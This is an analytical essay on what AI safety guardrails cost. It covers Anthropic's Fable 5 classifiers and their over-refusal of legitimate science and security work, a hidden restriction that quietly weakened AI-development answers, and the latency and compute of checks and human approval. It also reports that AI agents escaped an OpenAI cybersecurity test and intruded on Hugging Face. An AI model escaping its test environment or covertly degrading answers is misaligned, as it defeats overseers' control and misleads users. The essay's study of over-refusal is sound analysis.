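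The same classifiers do stop harmful requests. Anthropic reports that an outside partner tried single requests for help with planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences, and that Fable 5 complied with none. *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release*, a post by the file storage company Box, highlights another of Anthropic's results, in which Mythos 5 succeeded 88.4% of the time on a test involving vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and Fable 5 scored zero. For that test, Anthropic had set Fable 5 to block flagged requests without falling back to Opus 4.8. That setting would block an engineer paid to secure Firefox as well as an attacker.

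### The hidden restriction

Unlike Fable 5's other restrictions, the one on AI development originally made the system's answers less effective without notifying the user. It applied when the system detected a request about cutting-edge work, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic had disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

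That is 30 requests in 100,000, but most of them would come from a small group of people who were likely to object. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead an Anthropic project to build an AI scientist, suggested that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would get worse help with the AI part of their work. Anthropic described the target as much narrower in its system card and expected no effect on the vast majority of AI research.

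A hidden restriction also keeps users from finding out which description is right. A researcher who gets a visible fallback on a harmless request can count it, complain or use another model. But if she gets a deliberately weakened answer, she may conclude that the model isn't good at the task or that her idea doesn't work. Neither she nor her employer can then include the lost work in an estimate of safety overhead.

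Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and said it would make the restriction visible, but didn't remove it. According to the company's statement, reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. Willison, a software developer, welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop the whole category.

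Anthropic said it kept the safeguard secret because users can probe a visible one to find its limits. A visible safeguard therefore has to be more robust, while Anthropic could aim a hidden one more narrowly and cause very few false alarms. When it gave up the secrecy, it warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. Making a guardrail visible can therefore interfere with some legitimate work. It's probably still worth doing, because if users can't see the mistakes, the developer has only its own estimate of how many there are.

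### What independent testers found

Several organisations tested Fable 5 in June, and its classifiers interfered with the tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, gathers their results. Each tester had to decide whether to count answers from Opus 4.8 towards Fable 5's score.

Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on a composite of ten tests, counted those answers. Opus 4.8 stepped in on roughly 8% of the tasks, mostly science questions, and the blended score still put Fable 5 in first place. Vals AI, which runs tests of economically useful work, scored the model both ways:

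| | With fallback to Opus 4.8 | With refusals counted as failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The 37.6-point gap on GPQA Diamond is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. The classifiers therefore blocked more than a third of a test of ordinary academic science. A customer would have had the second-best score on Vals AI's ranking with the fallback switched on and the 94th-best without it.

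The fallback worked well there because the weaker model could already answer most of the questions. It did less well on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks using software tools. Fable 5 refused about 35% of these, sometimes switching to Opus 4.8 partway through. It passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, compared with 17.6% of those where Opus 4.8 took over. Switching probably lowered the results, since Opus 4.8 scored only 15.8% on the exam by itself. But the classifiers may also have flagged harder tasks, so the difference doesn't directly measure the effect of switching.

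Overall, Fable 5 passed 22.0% of the exam with Opus 4.8's help, behind the 24.0% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The article doesn't explain how the testers combined the two pass rates to get 22.0%, and a 65:35 mix gives 21.0%.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, didn't run its verified tests on Fable 5 because of Anthropic's data retention rule. Anthropic required all users of the model to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, partly to help it detect attacks, and the foundation declined to hand over its private questions on those terms. A classifier's false-alarm rate doesn't count this kind of loss, because it includes only the requests that people send.

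Comparing Fable with Mythos comes closer to isolating the safeguards' effect, since both use the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the successors to both models in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. If the stricter safeguards explain the whole gap, they kept Fable 5.1 from completing about one in twelve of the tasks that Mythos 5.1 could complete, even with other models taking over after a safeguard flagged a request.

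The gap was much smaller in a later pair of models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2 on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research. Anthropic had earlier put the standard error on this test at around four points, so a gap of 0.7 points could easily be chance. The smaller gap also doesn't show that the later safeguards reduced performance less, because the two comparisons use different tests.

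### Why averages hide the loss

When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, the science score fell by 37.6 points but the overall index fell by only 0.22. This would happen if the science test made up about 0.6% of the index, so the index must depend almost entirely on work that the classifiers don't affect. The index would mislead a chemist choosing a model, though someone who needs one for contracts or accounts could rely on it.

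Anthropic's average of under 5% of sessions can hide losses in the same way. Consider a fictional company in which the security team accounts for 4% of all sessions:

| | Share of all sessions | Sessions with a fallback | Contribution to the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security team | 4% | 80% | 3.2 points |
| Everyone else | 96% | 1% | 1.0 point |
| Whole company | 100% | | 4.2% |

The company's average fallback rate is below 5%, yet its security team can hardly use the model. If the team's rate doubled from 40% to 80%, the average would rise by only 1.6 points, which a manager might attribute to an unusual month. Box makes the same point about Anthropic's figure, noting that security teams aren't a representative sample of sessions.

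A low average is still good evidence about the total amount of disruption, and the security team's experience doesn't show that Fable 5 was failing most customers. But a company can't tell from the average whether its own staff are among the few who are badly affected, so it has to count fallbacks separately for each team or type of task.

Companies using the API can do this, but they have to be careful about which model they record. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide for developers on Anthropic's platform, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn that statistics based on the requested model will be wrong whenever another model answered. They also point out that each request needs its own fallback setting. For example, if a programmer leaves it out of a retry button, a flagged request from that button will get a refusal instead of an answer from Opus 4.8.

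### Who pays for a blocked request

A false alarm can cost the customer money as well as deny them a good answer. At launch, Anthropic didn't charge for the text of a request if a classifier blocked it before Fable 5 had produced any output. The company also reduced the cost of passing a long conversation to Opus 4.8. The model taking over normally has to process and store the earlier text, at 1.25 to 2 times the basic input price. After a fallback, Anthropic charged a tenth of the basic price, according to Bricken and colleagues.

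Anthropic has since started charging for requests that its biology, distillation or AI-development classifiers stop before any output, though it still does not charge for those stopped by its cybersecurity classifiers. If a block comes partway through an answer, the customer pays for the input and for whatever the model has already written. If a request falls back to a second model, the customer also pays for that model's answer at its own rates, but receives a credit towards the cost of the switch.

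Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Someone who sends thousands of requests to find a gap in a classifier now has to pay for the ones that fail. The company chose these three subjects because its false-alarm rates were lowest for them as of September 2026, but the help page doesn't give the rates.

At Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million input tokens, a researcher who submits a 50,000-token document and triggers the biology classifier pays 50 cents before receiving an answer. A thousand such false alarms would cost $500, much less than the £12,000 of lost work in the example above. The charge matters mainly because it shifts the cost from Anthropic to the customer. Under the launch rules, Anthropic lost some revenue on each early block, which gave it a financial reason to reduce false alarms. That reason is now weaker in three subjects, although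 customers can still switch providers.

Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*).

### Retuning the classifiers

Anthropic acknowledged that many users found Fable 5's safeguards too broad, and it has adjusted them several times. The first change, a new cybersecurity classifier in use from July, flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, as Anthropic said when it announced the classifier.

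In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology safeguards. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag, describing harmless uses in more detail, and consulted internal and external experts. After retraining the classifier on examples based on the new rules, the company measured about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks across its products.

Most of the improvement was in everyday questions, such as what a blood test means. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to another model, now the newer Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. A month later, the company described the 85% more narrowly, as the reduction in flags on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. A hospital laboratory would probably have seen a smaller drop in interruptions than the 85% announced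 in August.

The update's effect on total fallbacks also depends on what people use a product for. If biology caused 40% of the fallbacks in a chat app, the update would remove 34% of the app's total. In a coding tool where biology caused 10%, it would remove 8.5%.

In September, Anthropic also changed its cybersecurity safeguards. Users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5's previous safeguards. Anthropic also summarised this as 60% fewer false positives, which is a different claim, because part of the reduction came from a decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities, a task the company had previously restricted. The 60% combines the effect of permitting more requests with the effect of a classifier that is better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

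Both figures come from Anthropic, and Axios reported them as the company's claims without testing them. Anthropic didn't say in either announcement how many harmful requests the revised classifiers missed. In August, it said it had verified that the new biology classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gave no rate. In September, it said that extensive testing, some of it by outside organisations, had found no critical-severity way around Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. That is reassuring about the worst failures, but it doesn't show what share of ordinary harmful requests gets through.

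The missing number could change whether a retuning is worthwhile. In the example with 100,000 requests, an 85% reduction would cut the false alarms from 1,000 to 150 and save 850 requests worth £10,200. If the company achieved this with a better classifier that still caught nine harmful requests, it would keep the whole saving. If it used a more lenient setting that caught only six, the three extra harmful requests let through, at £10,000 of damage each, would cost £30,000, nearly three times the saving.

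The safeguards have spread even as Anthropic has made them more precise. Fable 5.2 still reroutes many queries about cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Claude Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's because it is more capable in biology than Opus 5. It also has similar classifiers for AI development. A customer who chose an Opus model to avoid interruptions may start to see them after an upgrade. Anthropic was responding to a more capable model, so this isn't reflexive regress. But if each new generation crosses the same threshold, the restrictions will cover a growing share of the models people use.

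Anthropic has set up verification programmes that give vetted organisations working in restricted areas access to models with more permissive safeguards. Checking who is asking can distinguish a penetration tester from a malicious hacker even when their requests are worded the same way. But vetting takes staff time, and people who don't qualify or haven't yet applied will still have legitimate work blocked or downgraded.

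### Refusals by the model itself

Even with perfect classifiers, the model itself would still refuse some harmless requests. Researchers test for this over-refusal with prompts that look harmful but aren't. XSTest (2023), an early set of such prompts, includes a question about how to "kill" a computer process. OR-Bench (2024) is much larger.

The tests are useful for comparing models, as long as researchers also try prompts that really are harmful. Otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

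For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports "very low rates of over-refusal" on harmless prompts related to its general usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias and integrity. Yet Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions about biology and cybersecurity. These findings are compatible because they cover different subjects, and the classifiers caused the refusals in Vals AI's tests. Anyone relying only on the over-refusal results would badly underestimate how much work the deployed system refuses.

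Adding a filter can also undo some of the benefit of a well-trained model. In *Safe Responses Matter*, Li and Zhan (2026) took prompts from XSTest, generated matching pictures, and gave both to LLaVA 1.6, an open research model that accepts images and text. Refusals rose substantially when they put existing filters in front of the model. They attribute this to the filters judging only the request. Many models already answer a risky request with a warning or a refusal, so a filter that blocks the request may prevent no harm and lose a useful answer.

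Li and Zhan propose instead a classifier that uses the model's internal state to predict whether the coming answer will be harmful. In their experiments, it matched the safety of existing methods and blocked far fewer harmless requests. It might let an arson victim's letter through, since the answer is only a decision about her claim. The classifier needs access to the model's internals, so a developer could add one to its own system, but an insurer that rents a closed model could not.

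## Computing cost, delay and tempo

Even a filter that correctly lets the arson victim's letter through has to read it first, which uses computing power and may make the customer wait. Most of these waits last a fraction of a second and nobody notices them. They begin to matter when a task contains dozens of checks, or when the system faces an opponent who will act during the delay.

### Delay in a single answer

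Suppose a customer asks the insurer's chat assistant whether her policy covers a fence that blew down. Without any checks, the model takes half a second to produce its first word and another six seconds to write the rest. The assistant streams the answer, so she can read each word as the model writes it.

The insurer adds three checks on her question, which take 40, 60 and 150 milliseconds (ms, or thousandths of a second). If k checks take times t₁, t₂, …, tₖ, the delay is

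in sequence: t₁ + t₂ + … + tₖ

in parallel: max(t₁, t₂, …, tₖ)

In this case, the delay is 250 ms if the checks run one after another and 150 ms if they run at the same time. Running them in parallel doesn't reduce the total computation and can increase it, because the later checks run even on requests that the first one blocks.

The insurer could also start the model at the same time as the checks. All three checks would finish before the model's first word was ready, so the customer wouldn't notice them. The model would do a little work on requests that the insurer then blocks, which costs almost nothing if there are few of them.

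The delay from a check on the answer is harder to hide. Suppose an output filter needs the complete text and takes 200 ms to read it. With the input checks run in sequence, the whole answer is ready after 6.95 seconds instead of 6.5, an increase of 7%. But the customer waits 6.95 seconds for the first word instead of half a second, about fourteen times as long. A program that needs the complete answer before it can act would be delayed by only 7%.

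Developers can avoid most of this wait by checking the answer while the model is writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an output filter that Anthropic built this way. After each token, the filter scores how likely the finished answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the stream if the score is too high. The stop has to be quick because text the user has already read can't be taken back. During testing, an implementation error let through up to 128 more tokens, roughly a paragraph, after the filter had flagged an answer.

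Average times can also be misleading when checks run in parallel, because the customer has to wait for the slowest one. Suppose that each of five parallel checks takes 50 ms on 95% of requests and 500 ms on the rest, perhaps because a server is busy. If the slow spells are unrelated, at least one check is slow on 23% of requests (1 − 0.95⁵). An extra parallel check can therefore add delay even if it is no slower than the others.

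### Delay in a 50-step task

An agent usually can't choose its next step until it has seen the result of the last one, so the delays at each step add up. Suppose the insurer's agent needs 50 steps to settle a complicated fire claim, and each step takes three seconds of the model's time and one second for a tool, such as a search of the policy database. Without checks, the task takes 200 seconds. Running the four checks from the previous example in sequence adds 450 ms to each step, or 22.5 seconds in all, an increase of 11%. A guardrail that takes four seconds to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict on each step would add 200 seconds, doubling the original time.

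The insurer could reserve the slow reasoning guardrail for steps with consequences outside the system. If only five of the 50 steps send money or messages, the guardrail adds 20 seconds instead of 200. Or the insurer could let the agent continue while the guardrail checks the previous step. This removes nearly all the delay, but the guardrail may flag a payment after it has left the account. Checking in parallel works better for steps the agent can undo, like editing a draft.

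### What researchers have measured

Guardrail developers often work to a limit of about 50 ms per check. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) describes a filter built to this limit for questions about Chinese law and company compliance. A conventional text classifier on an ordinary processor checks each question first. If its confidence is low, the question goes to a language model with 322 million parameters, which runs on a specialised Huawei chip. According to Chen, guard models with billions of parameters that generate their verdicts as text typically take 200 to 600 ms.

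The small model took 21.77 ms on average, and the complete system took 41.63 ms. The system met the 50 ms limit, which applied to the average, but the slowest 5% of requests took more than about 76 ms. The 76 ms figure is rough because the live test had only 130 requests.

The conventional classifier alone averaged 38.91 ms, so the first stage, which was meant to be fast, seems to be slower than the model it was supposed to spare. The comparison isn't exact, because that model's 21.77 ms covers only its own computation. The two-stage design kept 123 of the 130 requests off the specialised chip, which may matter a lot to a company with few such chips, but it probably didn't save any time.

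Checks on agents tend to take longer because there is more to read. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) audited four weeks of work by a marketing agent at an online retailer. The auditor, a language model, reviewed what the agent had done so far before judging its next action. Half of the audits took less than 430 ms, but 5% took more than 1.9 seconds. They cost about $0.0028 per action on average, or 14 cents for a 50-step task.

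If the audit at each step took 430 ms, a 50-step task would take 21.5 seconds longer. The real delay would probably be longer, because a few slow audits raise the total. With a 5% chance of a slow audit at each step, 92% of 50-step tasks would include at least one. These figures are estimates of what live checking would add, because the audits were run on stored records. Cong and colleagues suggest auditing actions with outside effects before they happen, and auditing internal ones later or by sampling.

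A faster check that reads only the proposed action would have missed most of what this auditor found. Cong and colleagues wrote 100 test cases in which a routine-looking action broke company policy because of something earlier in the task, such as confidential prices that the agent had copied into a draft email. Checking the action alone caught 9% of the violations, and checking it against the earlier steps caught 96%. Because they designed the last action in each case to look harmless, the gap would be smaller in ordinary work. Still, some of the delay clearly comes from work that improves detection.

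The largest measured delays come from simulated household robots. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the robots 300 harmless household tasks, with a language model planning their movements. They ran the tasks with no guardrail and then with each of six guardrails, some in several configurations, and repeated the experiment with a second planning model. The ratios in the table are the average time per task with the guardrail divided by the average time without it, so 2 means that tasks took twice as long.

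| Guardrail | How it decides | Its own time per task (GPT-4o planner) | Ratio with GPT-4o | Ratio with DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules | 0.00 s | 1.03 | Slightly above 1 |
| Llama Guard and EMBGuard (eight configurations) | Trained classifier | 0.12–0.60 s | 0.96–1.15 | 0.91–2.22 |
| MADRA | Debate between several language-model agents | 9.72 s | 2.67 | 4.70 |
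| RoboGuard | A language model adapts safety rules to each scene | 7.59 s | 2.77 | 15.05 |
| RoboSafe | A language model reasons about every movement | 22.81 s | 4.45 | 20.40 |

The delay on harmless tasks therefore ranged from nothing to about twenty times the normal duration, depending mostly on whether the guardrail consulted a large language model. The averages include harmless tasks that a guardrail wrongly blocked, which end early, so a ratio below 1 doesn't mean that the guardrail made the robot faster. RoboSafe blocked 91% of the harmless tasks with the GPT-4o planner, so a task that it allowed to finish may well have taken more than 4.45 times as long as normal.

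The ratios also depend on how quickly the robot works without a guardrail. If RoboSafe's 22.81 seconds account for the whole slowdown with GPT-4o, an unguarded task took only about 6.6 seconds. A real robot might need ten minutes to tidy a kitchen, and the same 22.81 seconds would add less than 4%. The delay would hardly matter for tidying, but a robot that has to stop when a child runs past can't wait for a language model to respond.

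### How Anthropic reduced the cost

A guardrail that is slow or needs a lot of computing power can be made faster or more efficient. The best evidence is the history of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for help with chemical, biological and other weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic generates training examples for them from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

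The early 2025 version had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Sharma and colleagues reported that it increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%, which is close to the 25% per layer in the earlier insurer example. They also reported that it raised the refusal rate on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the computation its classifiers needed. Anthropic first replaced the two older classifiers with a single larger one that assessed each answer together with the question. This made the system harder to fool but increased the computation needed by half.

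They then split the work between two classifiers. A cheaper one, about a third of the size, read everything and passed the suspicious tenth to the larger one. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per conversation, the average cost is

1/3 + 10% × 1 = 0.43 units

The lightweight first classifier accounts for 77% of this compute because it runs on every conversation. To save much more, Anthropic had to make that first check use almost no compute.

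It did this with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that a model computes internally as it writes. The model computes these numbers anyway, so the probe adds very little work. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. In the final system, the probe checks every conversation and passes about 5.5% of them to the larger classifier. This reduces the average computation to about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the amount with two classifiers.

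| System | Computing cost (2025-style system = 100) | Requests refused per 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 73 |
| One larger classifier | 150 | 38 |
| Cheap classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 36 |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5 | 50 |

The saving in compute is real but smaller than the headline figure. The "40x" reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report is relative to the compute-heavy single classifier, while the final system uses about 29 times less compute than the 2025 design. Some of the saving came from newer models and better engineering, which alone cut the larger classifier's compute to a third.

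Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05% for their system, about a third lower than the 0.073% they measured for a system of the older design. The reduction looks much larger, nearly 90%, when they compare their rate with the 0.38% in the earlier paper. The last round of savings raised refusals from 36 to 50 per 100,000. These rates include correct refusals, and they apply to a much narrower subject than Fable 5's classifiers cover.

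If the old system added 23.7% to the model's compute and the new one uses 3.5% as much as the old, the new overhead should be about 0.8%. This agrees fairly well with Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1%, which *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, cites for traffic to Claude Opus 4. The share depends on the model, since the same classifier adds proportionally less to a model that uses more compute. At 1% per layer, even five layers that re-examined everything beneath them would add only about 5% to the compute used for a claim.

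All these measurements come from Anthropic. In its tests, the cheapest system also had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities, so the results don't show the company giving up protection to save money. One reason for the low rate is that the probe and the separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, so together they caught attacks that either would have missed alone.

An insurer that rents a closed model can't build such a probe, but it can still benefit from faster separate guardrails. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) started with a guardrail that writes out a harmless reading of a request, then a harmful one, and then compares the two. They trained a new version to do this internally, without writing it out. The new version ran 19.4 times faster on single requests and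 10.9 times faster on batches of 50, which are closer to the conditions of a busy service. It was slightly more accurate in six of nine comparisons and slightly less accurate in the other three.

The new guardrail can also produce a written explanation on request. If the insurer had to explain a blocked claim to a customer, it would pay to generate an explanation for that claim only, not for the thousands that went through.

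Reducing the computing power each check needs may not reduce the total, since a company may then check more things. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI monitors all tool use by its Astra model in external deployment for signs of misalignment, and acknowledges that this takes significant computing power. OpenAI also has a slower reasoning model that assesses content for safety. It uses small classifiers to choose what this model assesses, and sometimes runs the model in the background so users don't have to wait.

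### When a model checks its own answer

Some checking takes place inside the model, and a customer may notice it only as a longer wait and a larger bill. A reasoning model might work out that 17 × 24 is 408, then redo the multiplication two other ways before replying. This is probably the purest case of a system checking itself. It checks accuracy more than safety, but it uses capacity in the same way that safety checks do.

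Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how much reasoning comes after the first answer. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight open models and used another language model to find every point where a solution reached a possible answer. Human reviewers agreed with 94% of the points in a sample.

Depending on the model, between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens came after the first answer. These extra tokens raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. More than 90% of the re-examinations ended with the same answer as before, whether it was right or wrong, and usually fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. A model that misunderstood the problem the first time may well misunderstand it again, which would explain part of this result. The models also re-examined their answers more on easy problems than on hard ones,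 where a second look would presumably have been more useful.

Kang and colleagues then stopped the models early, once further checking seemed unlikely to change the answer. This saved 24.5% of the reasoning tokens and reduced accuracy by no more than 2.9%. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose each answer uses 10p of computing, and stopping early causes 2.9 more wrong answers in every hundred. The insurer would save £2.45 per hundred answers, so stopping early pays only if a wrong answer costs less than about 84p. A wrong answer might cost less than that for a chatbot that recommends films, but an insurer that can lose £1,500 on one claim should let the model keep checking.

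Self-checking is also useful in training. The researchers trained two smaller models on worked solutions, some of which stopped at the first answer while others continued to the sixth. With the same total amount of text, training on the longer solutions gave accuracy about four points higher. Nearly all the gain came from better first answers rather than corrections. A developer that removed the apparently wasteful checking from its training data might therefore get a worse model.

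The study covered only mathematics, where a wrong answer is easy to identify, and used models from 2025. The proportions could be quite different for a newer model checking whether an invoice matches a policy.

### Tempo

A delay does more harm when someone else is acting in the meantime. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and military theorist, described conflict as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting (working out what the observations mean), deciding and acting. The side that completes the cycle faster can change the situation before its opponent has finished responding to the last change. The slower side can then make sensible decisions based on circumstances that have already changed.

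Suppose an attacker takes one action every a seconds, a defender needs t seconds for a full cycle, and safety layers add g seconds to it. For each response by the defender, the attacker takes

(t + g) / a

actions. The Hugging Face intrusion in July 2026 gives a rough value for a. In an article for SANS, Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, says the intrusion lasted about four days and left more than 17,000 recorded events. That is one event every 20 seconds on average, although the real activity came in bursts.

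A guardrail that adds half a second to the defender's cycle makes almost no difference against this attacker, who gains time for only a fortieth of an action. A guardrail that took 20 seconds would give the attacker time for one more action per cycle. This would be tolerable for a team of people who need an hour to respond, but could be serious for software that isolates a compromised machine within ten seconds. A refusal can cause a much longer delay. If defenders lost two hours finding and setting up another model, the attacker would have time for about 350 more recorded events.

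So the milliseconds that guardrail developers work to save rarely matter much for tempo. Defenders lose much more time if a guardrail refuses a necessary step and they have no other way of doing it.

### The Hugging Face responders

The attackers were AI agents that had escaped from an OpenAI cybersecurity test, although Hugging Face didn't know this at first. Its AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, and its staff then needed to find out what the agents had done. In Boyd's terms, they had observed the attack and now had to orient themselves.

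Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the responders first used leading commercial models over the internet. To analyse the logs, they had to submit many real attack commands and pieces of malicious code, and the providers' guardrails blocked these requests. Hugging Face writes that the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. They ran it on their own machines, so the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company. They used it to analyse more than 17,000 events, reconstruct the timeline and work out which credentials the attackers had touched. Some of the evidence was misleading. Lee says the logs were full of the agents' monologues and test code that looked like malicious software.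 Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

That comparison shows how much the responders gained by using AI, but not how much time they lost to the guardrails. Calculating the lost time would require knowing how long the analysis would have taken if the first models had carried it out. Neither Hugging Face nor Lee gives a figure for it. Cisco Talos says that the switch delayed the response, but doesn't say by how much.

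It also isn't clear that the attackers gained from the delay. Lee says the refusals came in the middle of the response. If the agents were still active, every lost hour gave them more time to move between systems. If Hugging Face had already shut them out, the company only took longer to understand the damage. That would still matter to customers who needed to know whether to replace their passwords, but it isn't the kind of loss that Boyd's cycle describes.

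Other parts of the response may have affected its tempo more. Hugging Face's later improvements included an alert that reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The intruders had moved through several of its systems over a weekend, so the company may well have lost time waiting for people as well as for models.

Defenders can also gain tempo without speeding up their analysis. Lee recommends planting fake credentials and fake systems, which waste an automated attacker's time and reveal its presence. This increases a, the time between the attacker's useful actions. He also advises rebuilding machines from clean copies instead of using unreliable evidence to work out what the attacker did to each one. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure this way because its staff couldn't tell the leftover test code from real malicious software.

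### Access for defenders

Cisco Talos treats the incident as a warning about what it calls the "safety penalty", which attackers can avoid by choosing a model that doesn't refuse. It adds that open-weight models now reason nearly as well as hosted ones, so defenders gain less by accepting a hosted model's restrictions. In its view, security teams should have the final say over what their AI will do and should control the safeguards themselves.

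The incident supports part of this argument, since hosted models refused legitimate work and an open-weight model did the job. Talos's further claim that every refusal during a live incident "multiplies by zero" is harder to support, because the Hugging Face responders finished in hours despite the refusals. Talos replies that Hugging Face's business is hosting open-weight models, and that most companies couldn't have switched so easily. That is a fair point, and it suggests that the size of the penalty depends largely on what a company has prepared.

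Talos suggests several ways to prepare, each with a drawback. A company could run a model on its own hardware, but obtaining the chips can take months. It could rent computing capacity from a provider that adds no filters, but this capacity is often scarce. It could also keep using a hosted model and automatically send refused requests to a smaller model it controls, but it would then have to maintain two systems. Companies in the same industry could share a model, but they would all need it at once during an attack on the whole industry.

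Hugging Face drew a narrower conclusion from its own experience, that defenders should have a capable model vetted and ready to run before an incident. It says that this "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The advice is compatible with such measures because a provider can have good reasons to block a stranger's request even if the stranger turns out to be defending a network.

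Verified access, which Anthropic already offers to some vetted organisations, would let a provider relax its restrictions for a security team and keep them for everyone else. The team would get the strongest available model without buying hardware.

The team would have to apply for an exception long before it needed the access, because applying during a break-in would delay its response. Even then, Lee doubts that permission is enough and argues that the fallback should be a tested model. The provider's approval might not cover every type of request, or the provider might change its classifiers without the team noticing. A team can reduce this risk by regularly running logs from old incidents through the model and recording what it refuses.

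Verified accounts can also be stolen, a weakness that is hard to test for. The Hugging Face intruders stole credentials as they moved through the network. An intruder with the login for a verified account could use the less restricted model for the attack. The provider might then have to suspend the account while the defenders still needed it, whereas a model on a separate, clean machine would keep working.

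## Human approval and review

Most automated checks add no more than a few seconds. Human review can add hours, even if the reviewer needs only five minutes to decide, because other cases may be ahead in the queue.

### A queue with one reviewer

Suppose that one claims handler at the insurer approves all payments above £1,000. She spends five minutes on each on average, so she can clear 12 an hour. If λ cases arrive per hour and she can clear μ, the average time in hours from a case's arrival to her decision is

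W = 1 / (μ − λ)

| Cases arriving per hour | Share of her time spent reviewing | Average time per case, including the wait | Average number of cases waiting or under review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes | 5 |
| 11 | 92% | 60 minutes | 11 |
| 11.5 | 96% | 120 minutes | 23 |

If the reviewer's caseload rises 15%, from 10 cases an hour to 11.5, customers wait four times as long. At 12 or more cases an hour, the queue grows without limit.

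A queue forms even though the reviewer has time to spare overall, because cases arrive in bunches and she can't save an idle ten minutes in the morning for a busy afternoon. The closer she gets to full capacity, the longer she takes to clear each bunch.

This is the simplest standard model of a queue. It assumes that cases arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are very long. It also assumes that the reviewer takes cases in order without breaks and that no customer gives up waiting. The results are long-run averages, which a queue that starts the day empty may not reach within one working day.

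If every review took exactly five minutes, the average time to clear a case, including the review, would be 32.5 minutes instead of 60 at 11 cases an hour. Waits are longer when many claims arrive together after a storm.

A faster agent would not help, since the handler can review only 12 of these payments an hour. At 11 cases an hour, a second handler would reduce the average total time per case from 60 minutes to about six, but both handlers would be idle more than half the time. The handler could also review faster. At 11.5 cases an hour, cutting the average review from five minutes to four would reduce the average total time from 120 minutes to 17. Anyone with a long queue therefore has a strong incentive to read less carefully.

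### Approval fatigue

People may also develop approval fatigue, where they stop reading requests because there are so many and so few matter. Each request still interrupts someone but provides less protection.

The best evidence comes from Claude Code, which originally asked users to approve most commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, since a careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which is more telling, although they may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach.

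Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not why. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

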